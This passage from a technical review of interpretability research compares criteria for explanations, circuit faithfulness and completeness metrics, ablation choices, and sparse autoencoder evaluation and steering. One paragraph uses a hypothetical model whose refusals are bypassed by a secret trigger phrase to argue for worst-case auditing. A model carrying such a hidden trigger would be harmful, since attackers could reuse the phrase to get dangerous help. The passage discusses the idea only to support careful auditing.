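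Such cases are not necessarily rare. Counterfactual explanations, which show a person the nearest input with a good enough outcome, always provide recourse when it is available. Under weak conditions, they change abruptly only where several such inputs are equally near, and for a yes-or-no decision those points have no volume. But Fokkema and colleagues point out that the region around those points does have volume. Two nearly identical applicants on either side of an abrupt change can get opposite advice, and in extreme cases every applicant is close to one.

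They also give conditions under which the conflict disappears. Suppose the model makes a yes-or-no decision and there are no other constraints. If the acceptable inputs form a convex region, so that a straight line between any two of them stays inside it, the nearest acceptable input changes continuously as the original input changes. Linear models meet this condition, but most models of practical interest don't.

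Another way to avoid the conflict is to change what the explanation contains. In the photo example, the conflict arises because the explanation must give one answer when two are equally good. It could instead list every direction that works ("lighten or darken the background") or use a more abstract feature ("increase the contrast"). The same problem can arise with circuits, since several may be valid for one behaviour. If someone has to choose between the two criteria, Fokkema and colleagues would keep recourse and give up robustness, because the purpose of the explanation is to help the person.

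### How much of one criterion to give up for another

These proofs treat a criterion as something an explanation either meets or fails. Tadesse, Hüyük and colleagues (2024), in *Transparent Trade-offs between Properties of Explanations*, instead measure how far an attribution falls short on each criterion, then compute the attribution with the smallest weighted total. Their criteria are faithfulness, robustness, smoothness (similar features get similar numbers) and complexity. In symbols, they minimise

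λ₁ × faithfulness loss + λ₂ × robustness loss + λ₃ × smoothness loss + λ₄ × complexity loss

where the user chooses the weights λ. Several of these combinations have an exact solution or one that standard optimisation software can find quickly.

One of their test functions, reduced to a single feature, is f(x) = x + sin(3x), a steady upward trend with a wiggle on top. Its slope at x is 1 + 3cos(3x), which varies between −2 and 4. Take the faithfulness loss to be the average squared difference between the attribution and the slope. Take the robustness loss to be the average squared difference between the attributions at two inputs, over all pairs of inputs. Over a whole number of waves, the losses are:

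| Attribution at x | Faithfulness loss | Robustness loss | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 + 3cos(3x), the slope at that point | 0 | 9 | 9 |
| 1 + cos(3x), the best for equal weights | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| 1, the overall trend | 4.5 | 0 | 4.5 |

The three attributions rank in opposite order on faithfulness and robustness. The right choice depends on the question. Someone who plans to raise x very slightly needs the slope, because at some points a slight increase lowers the output. Someone who plans to raise x by 10 is better served by the trend, which predicts a rise of 10 and is never off by more than 2. A slope of −2 would predict a fall of 20.

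The conflict is stronger at some inputs than at others. Where cos(3x) is zero, the slope equals the trend and all three attributions agree. At the steepest points, the slope is 4 and the trend is still 1. An average over all inputs hides this variation. *Towards Quantifying Incompatibilities in Evaluation Metrics for Feature Attributions* (Decker and Tresp, 2026) presents an index that measures how systematically two criteria conflict on each sample, and a second tool that locates where in an attribution the trade-off is concentrated. The paper applies both to image classifiers.

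The slope in this example changes gradually with x, so it is robust by Fokkema and colleagues' definition. It does badly in the table only because the loss there compares inputs that may be far apart. Whether faithfulness conflicts with robustness can therefore depend on how robustness is defined.

Tadesse and colleagues write that an explanation can do best on all four criteria only if the function is linear, but their formulas create conflicts even then. The function f(x) = 2x does not itself force a conflict. Its slope is 2 everywhere, so the attribution 2 has no faithfulness or robustness loss and contains nothing superfluous. But they measure complexity by adding up the absolute sizes of the attributions, so an attribution of 0 scores better than 2, even though it is false and no simpler to read. Similarly, a linear model that multiplies one feature by 2 and a similar feature by 5 incurs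 a smoothness loss if the attribution is accurate.

Other apparent trade-offs come from inefficient methods. SmoothGrad, a popular attribution method, averages the slope over random points near the input, and users widen the neighbourhood hoping to gain robustness by giving up some faithfulness. In tests by Tadesse and colleagues, widening it left robustness unchanged on a cubic function and made both scores worse on an exponential one. For x³, the averaging adds the same amount to every slope, so the differences between slopes stay the same while every attribution moves further from the true slope. For the exponential, it multiplies every slope by the same factor above 1, which also widens the differences. Low faithfulness therefore doesn't imply a gain in robustness.

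Computing the best explanation for given weights doesn't settle who should choose the weights. Arrow's theorem is a further obstacle because it limits how anyone can merge several rankings into one.

### Whether a small error matters

A natural objection to the impossibility proofs is that they concern perfection or worst cases, and most people need neither. In *A Sim2Real Approach for Identifying Task-Relevant Properties in Interpretable Machine Learning*, Nofshin, Brown and colleagues (2024) describe a rejected loan applicant who may prefer a short list of factors, even if it leaves out some minor ones. If the objection is right, this applicant doesn't need the explanation that the proofs rule out. In their experiments, first with simulated users and then with real ones, robustness was the important property for answering "what if" questions.

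The other person is an employee who has to check whether the model used an illegal attribute such as gender. A small omission can defeat the purpose of this check, and faithfulness was the important property when participants looked for forbidden features.

Safety work often resembles the employee's task. Suppose a model refuses every dangerous request except those containing a particular phrase, which occurs in one request in a million. The explanation "it refuses dangerous requests" is almost always right. But an attacker who learns the phrase can use it every time, so the error rate over ordinary requests is a poor measure of the risk. Rao associates worst-case error with safety-critical applications, and notes that a guarantee about average error does not imply one about worst-case error.

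This is a good reason not to rely on averages, but it doesn't make the complexity gap theorem an obstacle to safety, because the theorem doesn't determine which inputs a simple explanation gets wrong. Rao's framework allows a regulator to specify the relevant inputs, the tolerable error on them and the acceptable form of explanation, so an explanation could be exact about dangerous requests and less precise about harmless ones, such as requests for poetry. In the example, adding "unless the request contains this phrase" would correct the error and make the explanation only a few words longer. An auditor would have to discover the phrase first, though, and none of these proofs shows how hard that is.

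## Measurements on circuits: faithful, complete and small

Circuits are well suited to measuring how far these criteria conflict in trained models, because a circuit's parts are specified exactly and an experimenter can switch any of them off. Wang and colleagues expressed their three criteria for circuits as formulas, which most later work uses or amends.

All three formulas start from one measure of performance. A model gives each candidate next word a raw score, the logit. For the sentence in which John gives a drink to Mary, the logit difference is the score for "Mary" minus the score for "John", so it is positive when the model prefers the right name. Write F(M) for the average logit difference of the whole model M over many such sentences, and F(C) for the average when the experimenter ablates everything outside the circuit C. GPT-2 small has an F(M) of 3.56 and prefers the right name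 99.3 percent of the time. The formulas are:

faithfulness gap = |F(M) − F(C)|

incompleteness = |F(M without K) − F(C without K)|

minimality score of a part v = |F(C without K) − F(C without K and v)|

Faithfulness here means sufficiency. To test completeness, the experimenter ablates the same subset K of the circuit's parts in both the circuit and the model, and checks that the two still match for every choice of K. If K is empty, this measures the faithfulness gap. If K is the whole circuit, it tests necessity by checking whether the model without the circuit does as badly as a model with everything ablated. Completeness therefore implies both sufficiency and necessity.

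The cases in between matter when a model has redundant components. Suppose a model has two identical parallel routes, either of which is enough to do the task. A circuit that includes only one route is perfectly faithful. But if the experimenter removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit has nothing left, while the model still works through the other route.

Minimality allows a choice of K for the same reason. In a circuit that contains both routes, removing a part of one changes nothing until the experimenter has removed the other. A part therefore passes if removing it makes a large difference for at least one K. By this definition, both routes belong in the circuit because the model uses both, even though one would be enough to reproduce the behaviour.

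### The indirect-object circuit

The 26-head circuit in GPT-2 small has a faithfulness gap of 0.46. The full model scores 3.56, so the circuit reaches 87 percent of the model's performance. Wang and colleagues compared it with a smaller circuit that leaves out the backup heads and the "negative" heads, which lower the score of the name they attend to. The smaller circuit's gap was 0.1, so it would be the better choice on faithfulness and size alone.

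The smaller circuit is much less complete, though. When the researchers ablated all the main copying heads in the full model, the logit difference fell by only 5 percent, because the backup heads took over. The smaller circuit can't recover this way. Removing random sets of heads, or a whole class of heads with the same job, easily exposed mismatches between the smaller circuit and the model. The full circuit stayed close to the model in these tests.

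The full circuit failed a harder version of the test. A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, too many to check, so Wang and colleagues searched for bad ones. They built up K one head at a time to make the mismatch as large as possible, and found sets with an incompleteness of up to 3.09, which is 87 percent of the model's logit difference. The smaller circuit did about equally badly in this search, so the advantage the full circuit has for typical choices of K disappears for the worst ones.

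Every head in the full circuit passed the minimality test, but the threshold was low. Some heads passed with scores of little more than 1 percent of the model's logit difference.

The team also tested the circuit without ablating anything. The circuit detects which name occurs twice, so repeating both names should cause errors. When the researchers inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before the last clause, the model rated the wrong name as more likely 23.4 percent of the time, up from 0.7 percent. When they repeated "John" instead, the error rate was 0.4 percent. These results support the main claim about the mechanism, although the researchers concede that someone could have found such sentences without knowing about the circuit.

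### Adding signals back and taking them away

The usual way of searching for circuits tends to miss backups. Most discovery methods run the model on the original sentence, replace one signal at a time with its value on an altered sentence, and keep the signals whose replacement changes the output. The reverse procedure runs the model on the altered sentence and restores one original signal at a time. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, showed that the two procedures find different parts. Which parts each one finds depends on how a component combines its incoming signals, and they describe three ways of combining signals as logic gates.

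| Gate | When the component acts | Effect of taking one signal away | Effect of adding one signal back |
|---|---|---|---|
| AND | Only if all its signals arrive | The component stops | Nothing |
| OR | If at least one signal arrives | Nothing | The component starts |
| ADDER | More strongly with each signal | Its effect shrinks | Part of its effect returns |

The words "not" and "good" behave like the inputs of an AND gate, while "boring" and "tedious" behave like the inputs of an OR gate. Removing signals finds all the inputs of AND and ADDER gates but misses those of OR gates. Adding signals back finds all the inputs of OR and ADDER gates but misses those of AND gates.

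Some methods do find part of an OR gate. A greedy search, which removes connections permanently, discards the first input it tests because the output stays the same without it. The second input is then indispensable, so the search keeps it. Runs that test the inputs in a different order can therefore return different circuits for the same behaviour.

The gates also show that sufficiency and necessity can require different circuits when the circuit must be as small as possible. The smallest circuit that reproduces the behaviour needs every input of the AND and ADDER gates, but only one input of each OR gate. The smallest circuit whose removal destroys the behaviour needs every input of the OR and ADDER gates, but only one input of each AND gate. (Chen and colleagues call the second property completeness, but it covers only the case in which K is the whole circuit.) If size didn't matter, one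 circuit could include all the inputs and be both sufficient and necessary.

Their remedy is to search in both directions at once. They tried this in GPT-2 small on three tasks with three discovery methods. The combined circuits were about as faithful as circuits of the same size from the usual search, and removing them did more damage. The combined circuits also varied less from run to run. For one method on the indirect-object task, two combined circuits of 5,000 connections differed in about 510 fewer connections, on average, than two ordinary ones.

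When Chen and colleagues matched the gates to the known heads, the OR gates almost always joined heads with the same function, while the AND gates typically joined heads with different functions. This fits the idea that OR gates contain the backup components. However, the gate labels depend on how many connections each search keeps. A connection is assigned to an AND gate if only the search that removes signals finds it, so if that search keeps too many connections, some inputs of ADDER gates are mislabeled as inputs of AND gates. The researchers reduced this risk by having both searches keep the same number of connections.

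### Necessity when other parts compensate

A backup head mostly stays inactive while the main heads work, so it isn't quite like an input of an OR gate, whose two inputs have equal roles. *Slaying the Hydra* (Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues, 2026) compares the situation to a standard puzzle about causes, in which Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's arrives first and breaks it. If she had not thrown, Billy's rock would have broken the bottle, so a simple test of necessity gives her throw no effect.

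The same test gives misleading scores for the heads in GPT-2 small. The researchers replaced the signals of one group of heads with their values on an altered sentence and measured the fall in the logit difference. The backup heads scored 0.74 and the main copying heads only 0.14. The researchers then held later components at their original values, so that they could not compensate, and averaged over different choices of which components to hold. The main heads now scored 1.16 and the backups 0.60.

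The corrected order better describes what the model normally does. The uncorrected scores are still informative for someone who wants to disable the behaviour, because the real model will compensate. The experiments partly support this. When Vaidyanathan and colleagues blocked compensation during their own search for circuits in GPT-2 small and Llama-3.1-8B, the resulting circuits scored worse on faithfulness and on two measures of the damage from removal. All three measures let the rest of the model respond freely.

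They call those two measures "kill" and "net". Write Y(S) for the average logit difference between the right and wrong answers when the experimenter replaces the signals of a set of heads S with their values on an altered prompt. Then:

kill(C) = [Y(no heads) − Y(C)] / [Y(no heads) − Y(all heads)]

net(C) = kill(C), capped at 1, minus the average damage to other tasks

A kill score of 1 means that removing the circuit hurts performance on the task as much as removing every head. The damage to another task is the circuit's kill score on that task, or zero if removal improves performance. Suppose removing a circuit for adding numbers gives a kill score of 0.9 on addition and an average of 0.7 on grammar and copying. The circuit is necessary for addition, but its net score of 0.2 suggests that it consists largely of general-purpose heads.

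On Qwen3-1.7B, one gradient-based method found circuits that matched the best competitors on kill in four of five tasks, but its net score was negative in three, meaning that removing the circuit hurt the other tasks more than the one it was supposed to explain. The method repeatedly ranked the same heads at the top for different tasks.

The team's discovery method, JuntaLearner, looks for sets of heads whose removal does damage. A rival method, Matryoshka Attribution, looks for sets that still work when the rest of the model is disrupted. Across 15 combinations of models and tasks, JuntaLearner's default version did better on kill in 12 and on net in 13, while Matryoshka Attribution did better on faithfulness in eight. Each method did best on the criterion closest to its training objective, so a ranking of discovery methods depends heavily on the criterion used.

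### How the form of ablation moves the score

All these scores also depend on how the experimenter ablates. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics Are Not Robust*, listed six choices, including whether to ablate whole components or single connections, what to replace their signals with, and at which words to replace them. No two of the seven earlier studies they reviewed had made the same six choices.

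They then tested the indirect-object circuit again with different choices. Wang and colleagues had ablated whole heads and found that the circuit recovers 87 percent of the model's logit difference. Ablating single connections instead raised the score, with a median well over 100 percent when the ablation respected the word positions that the circuit specifies. This is troubling because that version best matches the original claim, which was about particular connections at particular words. The score generally fell when they replaced signals with values from another sentence instead of an average, or when they ablated at every word position.

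A circuit's score can even depend on when the averaging is done. Suppose the model's logit difference is 1 on one sentence and 9 on another, and the circuit's is 2 and 7. Averaging the logit differences first gives 4.5 out of 5, or 90 percent. Calculating a percentage for each sentence gives 200 and 78 percent, which average 139 percent. Wang and colleagues averaged the logit differences first, and Miller and colleagues got substantially higher scores when they averaged the per-sentence percentages instead.

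An average also hides how much a circuit's scores vary from sentence to sentence. The middle half of the scores spanned up to 50 percentage points, and a few outliers were in the tens of thousands of percent. A circuit can therefore match the model on average by overshooting on some sentences and falling short on others. Miller and colleagues recommend reporting the worst case along with the average.

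Some of this variation reflects differences in the task, which the ablation helps to define, rather than error. The averages that Wang and colleagues used preserve the information that a name comes next, so the circuit only has to determine which name. Replacing signals with zero destroys that information, so the circuit must also include the components that determine that a name comes next.

The same thing happens in a tiny network compiled from a known program, which outputs the share of characters so far that are the letter x. One of its connections carries only the positions of the characters, which are the same for every text. Substituting values from another text leaves this signal intact, but substituting zero wipes it out, so whether the connection belongs in the "correct" circuit depends on the ablation. An earlier study tested three discovery methods that substituted values from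 other texts, but compared their results with the circuit that is correct when zeros are substituted. All three fell short. Once Miller and colleagues used the same ablation for the methods and the correct circuit, and adapted all three methods to work with connections, all three recovered the circuit perfectly.

### Scores across circuit sizes

A faithfulness score also depends on where the researcher stops adding parts. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, a benchmark for interpretability methods, therefore measured each discovery method at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1 percent of the model's connections to all of them. At each size they calculated:

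f = [F(C) − F(nothing)] / [F(M) − F(nothing)]

F(nothing) is the logit difference with everything ablated, so f is 0 for a useless circuit and 1 for one that matches the model. They summarized the curve of f against circuit size with two scores. The integrated circuit performance ratio (CPR) is the area under the curve, and higher is better. The integrated circuit-model distance (CMD) is the area between the curve and 1, and lower is better.

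CPR and CMD differ when a circuit outperforms the model, which can happen if the circuit leaves out parts that work against the right answer, like the negative heads in GPT-2 small. Suppose one method's circuits have an f of 0.9 at nearly every size and another's have an f of 1.2. The first method gets a CPR of about 0.9 and a CMD of about 0.1, and the second gets 1.2 and 0.2. The second method ranks higher on CPR because overshooting the model raises that score, but lower on CMD, where overshooting is an error. Mueller and colleagues recommend CPR for finding the parts that promote a behaviour, and CMD for explaining everything the model does on the task, including the parts that hinder its performance.

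When Vaidyanathan and colleagues compared JuntaLearner with Matryoshka Attribution on 12 of the benchmark's combinations of models and tasks, the ranking depended on whether they used CPR or CMD. Matryoshka Attribution had the higher CPR, mostly because of overshoot, but JuntaLearner had the better CMD, averaging about 0.24 against about 0.92.

Both scores also give little weight to small circuits, although the aim is to find small circuits. The step from 1 to 2 percent of a model's connections counts the same as the step from 50 to 51 percent. In one case from *Slaying the Hydra*, one ranking of heads recovered the behaviour from the smallest circuits onwards, while a second recovered nothing until about 1 percent and then overshot. The second ranking scored better on both CPR and CMD. The first scored better, by 0.76 to 0.59, on a third summary that spaces the sizes logarithmically. Any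 such summary combines results using weights that somebody has to choose.

The benchmark's results are also relevant to the problem of spare parts. Measuring the exact effect of ablating each connection gave the best CMD on GPT-2 small (0.02), but on Qwen-2.5 it gave 0.49, far worse than the 0.01 and 0.02 from two approximations that need less compute. Mueller and colleagues suggest this may be because the exact method's compute demands limited them to fewer examples. They add that the method has a more basic weakness, because the effects of ablating connections one at a time may not predict the effect of ablating many together.

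### Different circuits for one behaviour

If a search can return either input of an OR gate, two careful analysts may report different circuits. Two 2026 studies examined how much this matters, and their conclusions seem to conflict.

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) kept the task fixed and varied the words. In their copying task, a model reads five random words, a target word, ten more random words and the first five again, and has to produce the target. They drew the words from four bands, based on how often each word occurs in the training data, and added a control group that mixed the bands. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia models, open research models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters, using the same greedy search, ACDC, each time.

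The circuits had different connections but did much the same thing. In the largest model, repeated extractions from the same band shared as little as 21 percent of their connections. Yet across the five models, a circuit from one sample of words was 99 to 102 percent as accurate on another sample from its band. Connections that appeared for only one band raised accuracy on other bands 81 to 97 percent as much as on their own. In the four larger models, the connections that appeared in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject-verb agreement gave similar results.

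The circuits are not fully interchangeable. In the largest model, circuits from rarer words were 92 percent accurate on more common words, but circuits from more common words were only 72 percent accurate on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the circuits from rarer words being larger. The pattern did not hold on the agreement task.

The result also depended on testing exactly the connections that the search selected. Many studies are more lenient and keep every outgoing connection of any component that has at least one selected connection. The connections common to all five conditions were 51 to 99 percent accurate by that standard, but only 12 to 62 percent accurate when tested with just the selected connections.

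Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, reached the opposite conclusion by varying the analysis. The motive was the EU AI Act, which requires providers of high-risk systems to document the general logic of those systems. A circuit is useful as documentation only if a second competent analyst would report something compatible. Mahale took the indirect-object task in GPT-2 small and combined different discovery objectives, forms of ablation, altered sentences, evaluation metrics, size thresholds, prompts and random seeds. Every option came from a published implementation. Of 15,840 combinations, 7,561 produced a circuit.

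The median pair of circuits shared 4 percent of their connections. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a provider might file, and the statements differed in 73 percent of pairs. The most common statement attributed the behaviour to many components in the early layers (41 percent), and the second most common to a few components in the late layers (28 percent). The choice of evaluation metric had the most influence, but 59 percent of pairs still differed when everyone had to use the same one. Much of the remaining disagreement came from circuit size, but the layers held responsible still differed in 27 percent of pairs when Mahale compared only circuits of equal size and ignored size in the statement.

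Mahale then tested whether these circuits were different versions of one mechanism. Pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 60 percent of sentences, but their accuracies would produce almost all of that agreement by chance. Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance agreement, was 0.015, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement.

The two designs differ in several ways that could explain the contrast:

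| | Bayat Makou and colleagues | Mahale |
|---|---|---|
| Models | Five Pythia models | GPT-2 small |
| Main task | Copying a word | Choosing the indirect object |
| What varied | The input words | The analyst's choices |
| Accuracy of the circuits | At least 80 percent of the model's, except in the smallest model | 51 to 95 percent, depending on size |
| Test of sameness | Accuracy on other inputs | Agreement on individual examples, beyond chance |

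The quality of the circuits is probably the most important difference. A third of Mahale's circuits had only ten connections, and circuits of the least accurate sizes chose the right name out of two 51 percent of the time, which is about chance. Circuits that can't do the task have no reason to succeed on the same sentences. About half of the circuits qualified by passing a test of comprehensiveness, which checks whether removing a circuit does damage. As the gates show, a circuit can pass that test without being able to do the task alone. A strict auditor might not accept all of these analyses as equally defensible, even though each choice has a precedent.

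*Many Circuits, One Mechanism* gives evidence that the choice of method matters. At the same circuit size, a gradient-based method recovered only 2 to 15 percent of the accuracy of the four larger models, while ACDC recovered 79 to 99 percent. If the Pythia study had pooled the circuits from both methods, it too would have included many that were not interchangeable.

The tests of sameness also differ. In the four larger Pythia models, pairs of circuits were both right or both wrong on 78 to 93 percent of examples. These circuits were right 88 to 96 percent of the time on average, so two circuits with unrelated errors would still agree on 79 to 92 percent of examples. Although the Pythia circuits agreed much more often than Mahale's 60 percent, they might therefore also look unrelated by Mahale's corrected measure. There is reason to be cautious with that measure when circuits are accurate,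 because it then depends on a few errors, which could differ even between circuits that share a mechanism.

Transfer between inputs is not conclusive evidence of one mechanism either. To check that their procedure could detect real differences, Bayat Makou and colleagues trained small networks to copy from the prompt after one cue and use a memorised table after another. Circuits for one rule didn't work for the other, which shows that the procedure can distinguish circuits that do different things. But the two rules require different answers, so the check doesn't show that the procedure would distinguish two ways of computing the same answer.

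A fairer comparison would vary the analyst's choices but keep only circuits that do the task well. Mahale has registered plans for a smaller version of the study on Pythia-160m, one of the models Bayat Makou and colleagues used, which would remove one difference between the two studies. Both studies give reason not to present a single circuit as the mechanism. Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the extraction and keeping the connections that appear in most runs. Mahale wants providers to report what share of the defensible analyses supports their statement.

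Neither remedy would show whether the model works the way most analyses suggest, because the analyses could all share a bias. If every analyst removes signals one at a time, they will all tend to miss the same backups. The worst sets of heads in the indirect-object circuit leave a similar doubt. A mismatch of 3.09 may mean that the circuit omits heads the model relies on, or that removing an odd mixture of heads puts the network in a state it never reaches on ordinary text. Further ablations can't easily separate these explanations, because each ablation is open to the same objection. To tell them apart, researchers need models whose circuits they already know. In such models, the worse of two circuits has sometimes had the better faithfulness score.

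## Measurements on learned features and their text labels

A circuit shows which parts of a model carry out a behaviour, but not what each part represents. SAE features have text labels that describe what they represent, but using them adds two ways for an explanation to go wrong. The SAE may reconstruct the model's activations poorly, and the label may misdescribe the feature. Researchers score these two problems separately.

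### How researchers score an SAE

An SAE takes the model's activity at one layer, a list of numbers x (2,304 of them in Gemma-2-2B, a small open model from Google), and encodes it as a much longer list h in which most entries are zero. A decoder then turns h back into x̂, an approximation of x:

h = ReLU(W_E x + b_E)

x̂ = W_D h + b_D

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero, and training sets the values of W and b. Each entry of h is the activation of one feature, and the matching column of W_D is the direction in which that feature pushes the model's activity. In the basic design, training makes this total as small as possible:

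‖x − x̂‖² + λ‖h‖₁

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second adds up the sizes of the activations, which pushes the SAE toward using few features at a time. λ sets the balance between the two terms. Researchers usually report sparsity as L0, the average number of features active on each token (a word or piece of a word).

Either goal is easy to reach without the other. Principal component analysis, a standard way of re-expressing data, reconstructs x perfectly, but nearly all its components are active at once. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025) points out that an infinitely large dictionary could reach both goals, reconstructing everything with a single active feature, and still give no insight into the model.

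A third metric, loss recovered, measures how well the model works when the experimenter replaces x with x̂. Write H for the model's loss at predicting the next token, where lower is better:

loss recovered = (H with x̂ − H with zeros) / (H with x − H with zeros)

Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.9 with the SAE's reconstruction and 10.5 with the layer zeroed. The SAE then recovers 7.6 of the 8 that zeroing adds to the loss, or 95 percent. The score is high mainly because zeroing a whole layer is so destructive. The rise in loss from 2.5 to 2.9 still means that the model typically gives the right next token only about two-thirds of its former probability.

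Reconstruction error can similarly make an SAE look better than it is. In some models, a few extremely large activations put up to 99.9 percent of the variance along one direction. *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) describes an SAE that explained 99.96 percent of the variance but missed 33 percent of the variance outside that direction. The large direction also distorted the rankings of important features. On average, 47 of the 50 most important features had no match when the researchers retrained the SAE, compared with about 27 of 50 random ones. Removing the direction before training, and adding it back to the reconstruction afterwards, raised the share of top features common to two runs from 4–39.5 percent to 73–99.5 percent.

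Unlike these metrics, automated interpretability involves labels. In the version that Karvonen and colleagues use, a language model reads passages in which the feature is active, with the relevant tokens highlighted, and writes a label. A language model judge then gets the label and 14 new passages without highlights: two that activate the feature most strongly, two drawn with a preference for stronger activations, and ten drawn at random. The judge predicts which passages activate the feature, and the score is the share of correct predictions. Most features are rarely active, so a judge that always answered "none" would usually get the ten random passages right and score 71 percent. A score of 80 percent is only nine points above that baseline.

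### Better reconstruction, worse features

Until 2025, most proposals for a better SAE aimed to reduce reconstruction error at a given sparsity. Karvonen and colleagues tested whether reducing this error also improved the qualities people wanted from SAEs. They trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs and scored them on eight metrics, with most comparisons on Gemma-2-2B.

| Quality | Metric | What it tests |
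|---|---|---|
| Reconstruction | Loss recovered | Whether the model still predicts text well |
| Interpretability | Automated interpretability | Whether a judge can predict from the label when the feature is active |
| Concept detection | Sparse probing | Whether one or a few features can identify a known concept, such as positive sentiment |
| Concept detection | Absorption | Whether a feature has gaps that other features fill |
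| Disentanglement | RAVEL | Whether an edit can move Paris to Japan without changing the language Parisians speak |
| Disentanglement | Spurious correlation removal | Whether ablating a few features stops a classifier of professions from relying on gender |
| Disentanglement | Targeted probe perturbation | Whether ablating one concept's features leaves other concepts intact |
| Disentanglement | Unlearning | Whether suppressing features removes dangerous biology knowledge and little else |

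Absorption shows how the training goal can damage a feature. Every pig is a mammal, so an SAE with a "pig" feature and a "mammal" feature needs both to be active whenever a pig comes up. If it learns "pig" and "mammal except pig" instead, it needs only one. The result is sparser but harder to interpret, and the gaps are often arbitrary. A feature for words that start with S might be active on 95 percent of them and inactive on the rest for no apparent reason. Anyone using it as a detector would miss those words.

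The designs ranked differently from metric to metric. Gated SAEs recovered more loss than p-annealing SAEs but did worse on absorption. Matryoshka SAEs, which learn broad and narrow features together in a hierarchy, reconstructed activity less well than the leading designs at the same sparsity. But at the usual levels of sparsity they did best on five of the eight metrics, all five of which measure concept detection or disentanglement. With larger dictionaries, loss recovered and automated interpretability improved for every design, while absorption got worse. The best sparsity also varied by metric. Fewer active features often helped interpretability, while more active features reduced absorption and improved reconstruction and two of the disentanglement scores.

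Karvonen and colleagues conclude that good reconstruction at a given sparsity is necessary but not sufficient. The results do not make reconstruction worthless as a guide. The original ReLU design had the worst loss recovered, and every other design also beat it on absorption and on three of the four disentanglement metrics. The metric failed mainly at ranking the better designs. The evidence for Matryoshka SAEs is also narrower than five wins out of eight suggests, because the tests cover only concepts for which labelled data exist, and the advantage in removing spurious correlations did not appear on Pythia-160M, a much smaller model. (Researchers have since audited the reliability of the benchmark's own metrics.)

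### Interpretability against steering

People also use SAE features to steer a model, which means adding a feature's direction to the model's activity to change what it writes. Adding the direction of a "cake" feature, for example, should produce text about cake. In *Does higher interpretability imply better utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2025) tested whether SAEs with more interpretable features are also better for steering. They used 90 SAEs, covering five designs at six sparsity levels for each of three models (Gemma-2-2B, Gemma-2-9B and Qwen-2.5-3B). Each SAE had about 16,000 features.

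The interpretability score for each SAE is the average score of 100 random features on the 14-passage test. The steering test used the same 100 features and their labels. The steered model answered ten ordinary instructions, five to choose the best of six steering strengths and five to test that strength. A language model rated each answer from 0 to 2 on three criteria: presence of the concept in the label, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. The steering score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings. It is zero if any rating is zero, so an answer that only repeats "cake" gets no credit.

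To compare the two scores, they used Kendall's rank coefficient. Take every pair of SAEs and check whether the one with the higher interpretability score also has the higher steering score. If there are no ties, the coefficient is

τ = (pairs in the same order − pairs in opposite order) / all pairs

Kendall's τ is 1 if the two rankings are identical, 0 if they agree on the order of half the pairs, and −1 if one is the reverse of the other. Across the 4,005 pairs formed by the 90 SAEs, τ was 0.298 (95 percent confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42), which means the two scores put about 65 percent of pairs in the same order. Interpretability is therefore some guide to steering, but the more interpretable of two SAEs is the worse one for steering about a third of the time.

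The relationship depended strongly on sparsity:

| Active features per token, approximately | τ between interpretability and steering |
|---|---|
| 50 | 0.54 |
| 80 | 0.35 |
| 160 | 0.18 |
| 320 | 0.18 |
| 520 | −0.22 |
| 820 | −0.05 |

Each row compares only 15 SAEs, and only the first result is clearly different from zero. The two negative values come from SAEs with far more active features than people normally use; Karvonen and colleagues give 20 to 200 as the typical range. Within that range the association was always positive, though it was already weak at 160 active features. The average over the six rows is 0.17, lower than the overall 0.298, so part of the overall association probably comes from differences in sparsity that affect both scores. The association also varied by SAE design, with a τ of −0.20 for gated SAEs and 0.32 to 0.42 for the other four designs.

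Wang, Hu and colleagues suspected that many features don't steer the model, and looked for a way to pick out those that do. They amplified one feature at a time after the neutral opening "From my experience," and measured the change in the log-probability of the model's most likely next token. They ranked features by the size of this change, formed several subsets from the top of the ranking, and kept the subset that steered best for each SAE. Average steering scores more than doubled on all three models but stayed low on a scale that runs to 2, rising from 0.133 to 0.328 on Gemma-2-2B, from 0.142 to 0.289 on Gemma-2-9B and from 0.171 to 0.399 on Qwen-2.5-3B.

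They then report that the correlation with interpretability vanished (τ = −0.069) and conclude that, for the features that steer best, interpretability is at best irrelevant and may even be harmful. The measurement doesn't support this conclusion, because it relates interpretability to each SAE's percentage gain from selection, not to its steering score after selection. Suppose selection raises the steering score of a more interpretable SAE from 0.20 to 0.40 and that of a less interpretable one from 0.10 to 0.25. The less interpretable SAE gains 150 percent and the other only 100 percent, but the more interpretable SAE still steers better.

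Percentage gains are also relative to the original steering score, which tended to be higher for more interpretable SAEs. Those SAEs would therefore tend to show smaller percentage gains even if selection raised every SAE's score by the same amount. This could explain the slightly negative τ even if interpretability does no harm. The team also didn't measure interpretability again on the selected features, so the interpretability score still describes the original random sample. Some of the subsets contained only a handful of features. Testing the conclusion would require scoring the labels of the selected features and comparing those scores with how well the same features steer.

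The first result, 0.298, is better supported, but it is harder to interpret than it seems. The label comes from text that activates the feature, and the steering judge looks for the concept in that label. If a feature is active on text about business rivalry but makes the model write about war, its steering score will be low even if it reliably produces text about war. Some of the gap between interpretability and steering may therefore arise because labels describe what activates a feature rather than what the feature makes the model write.

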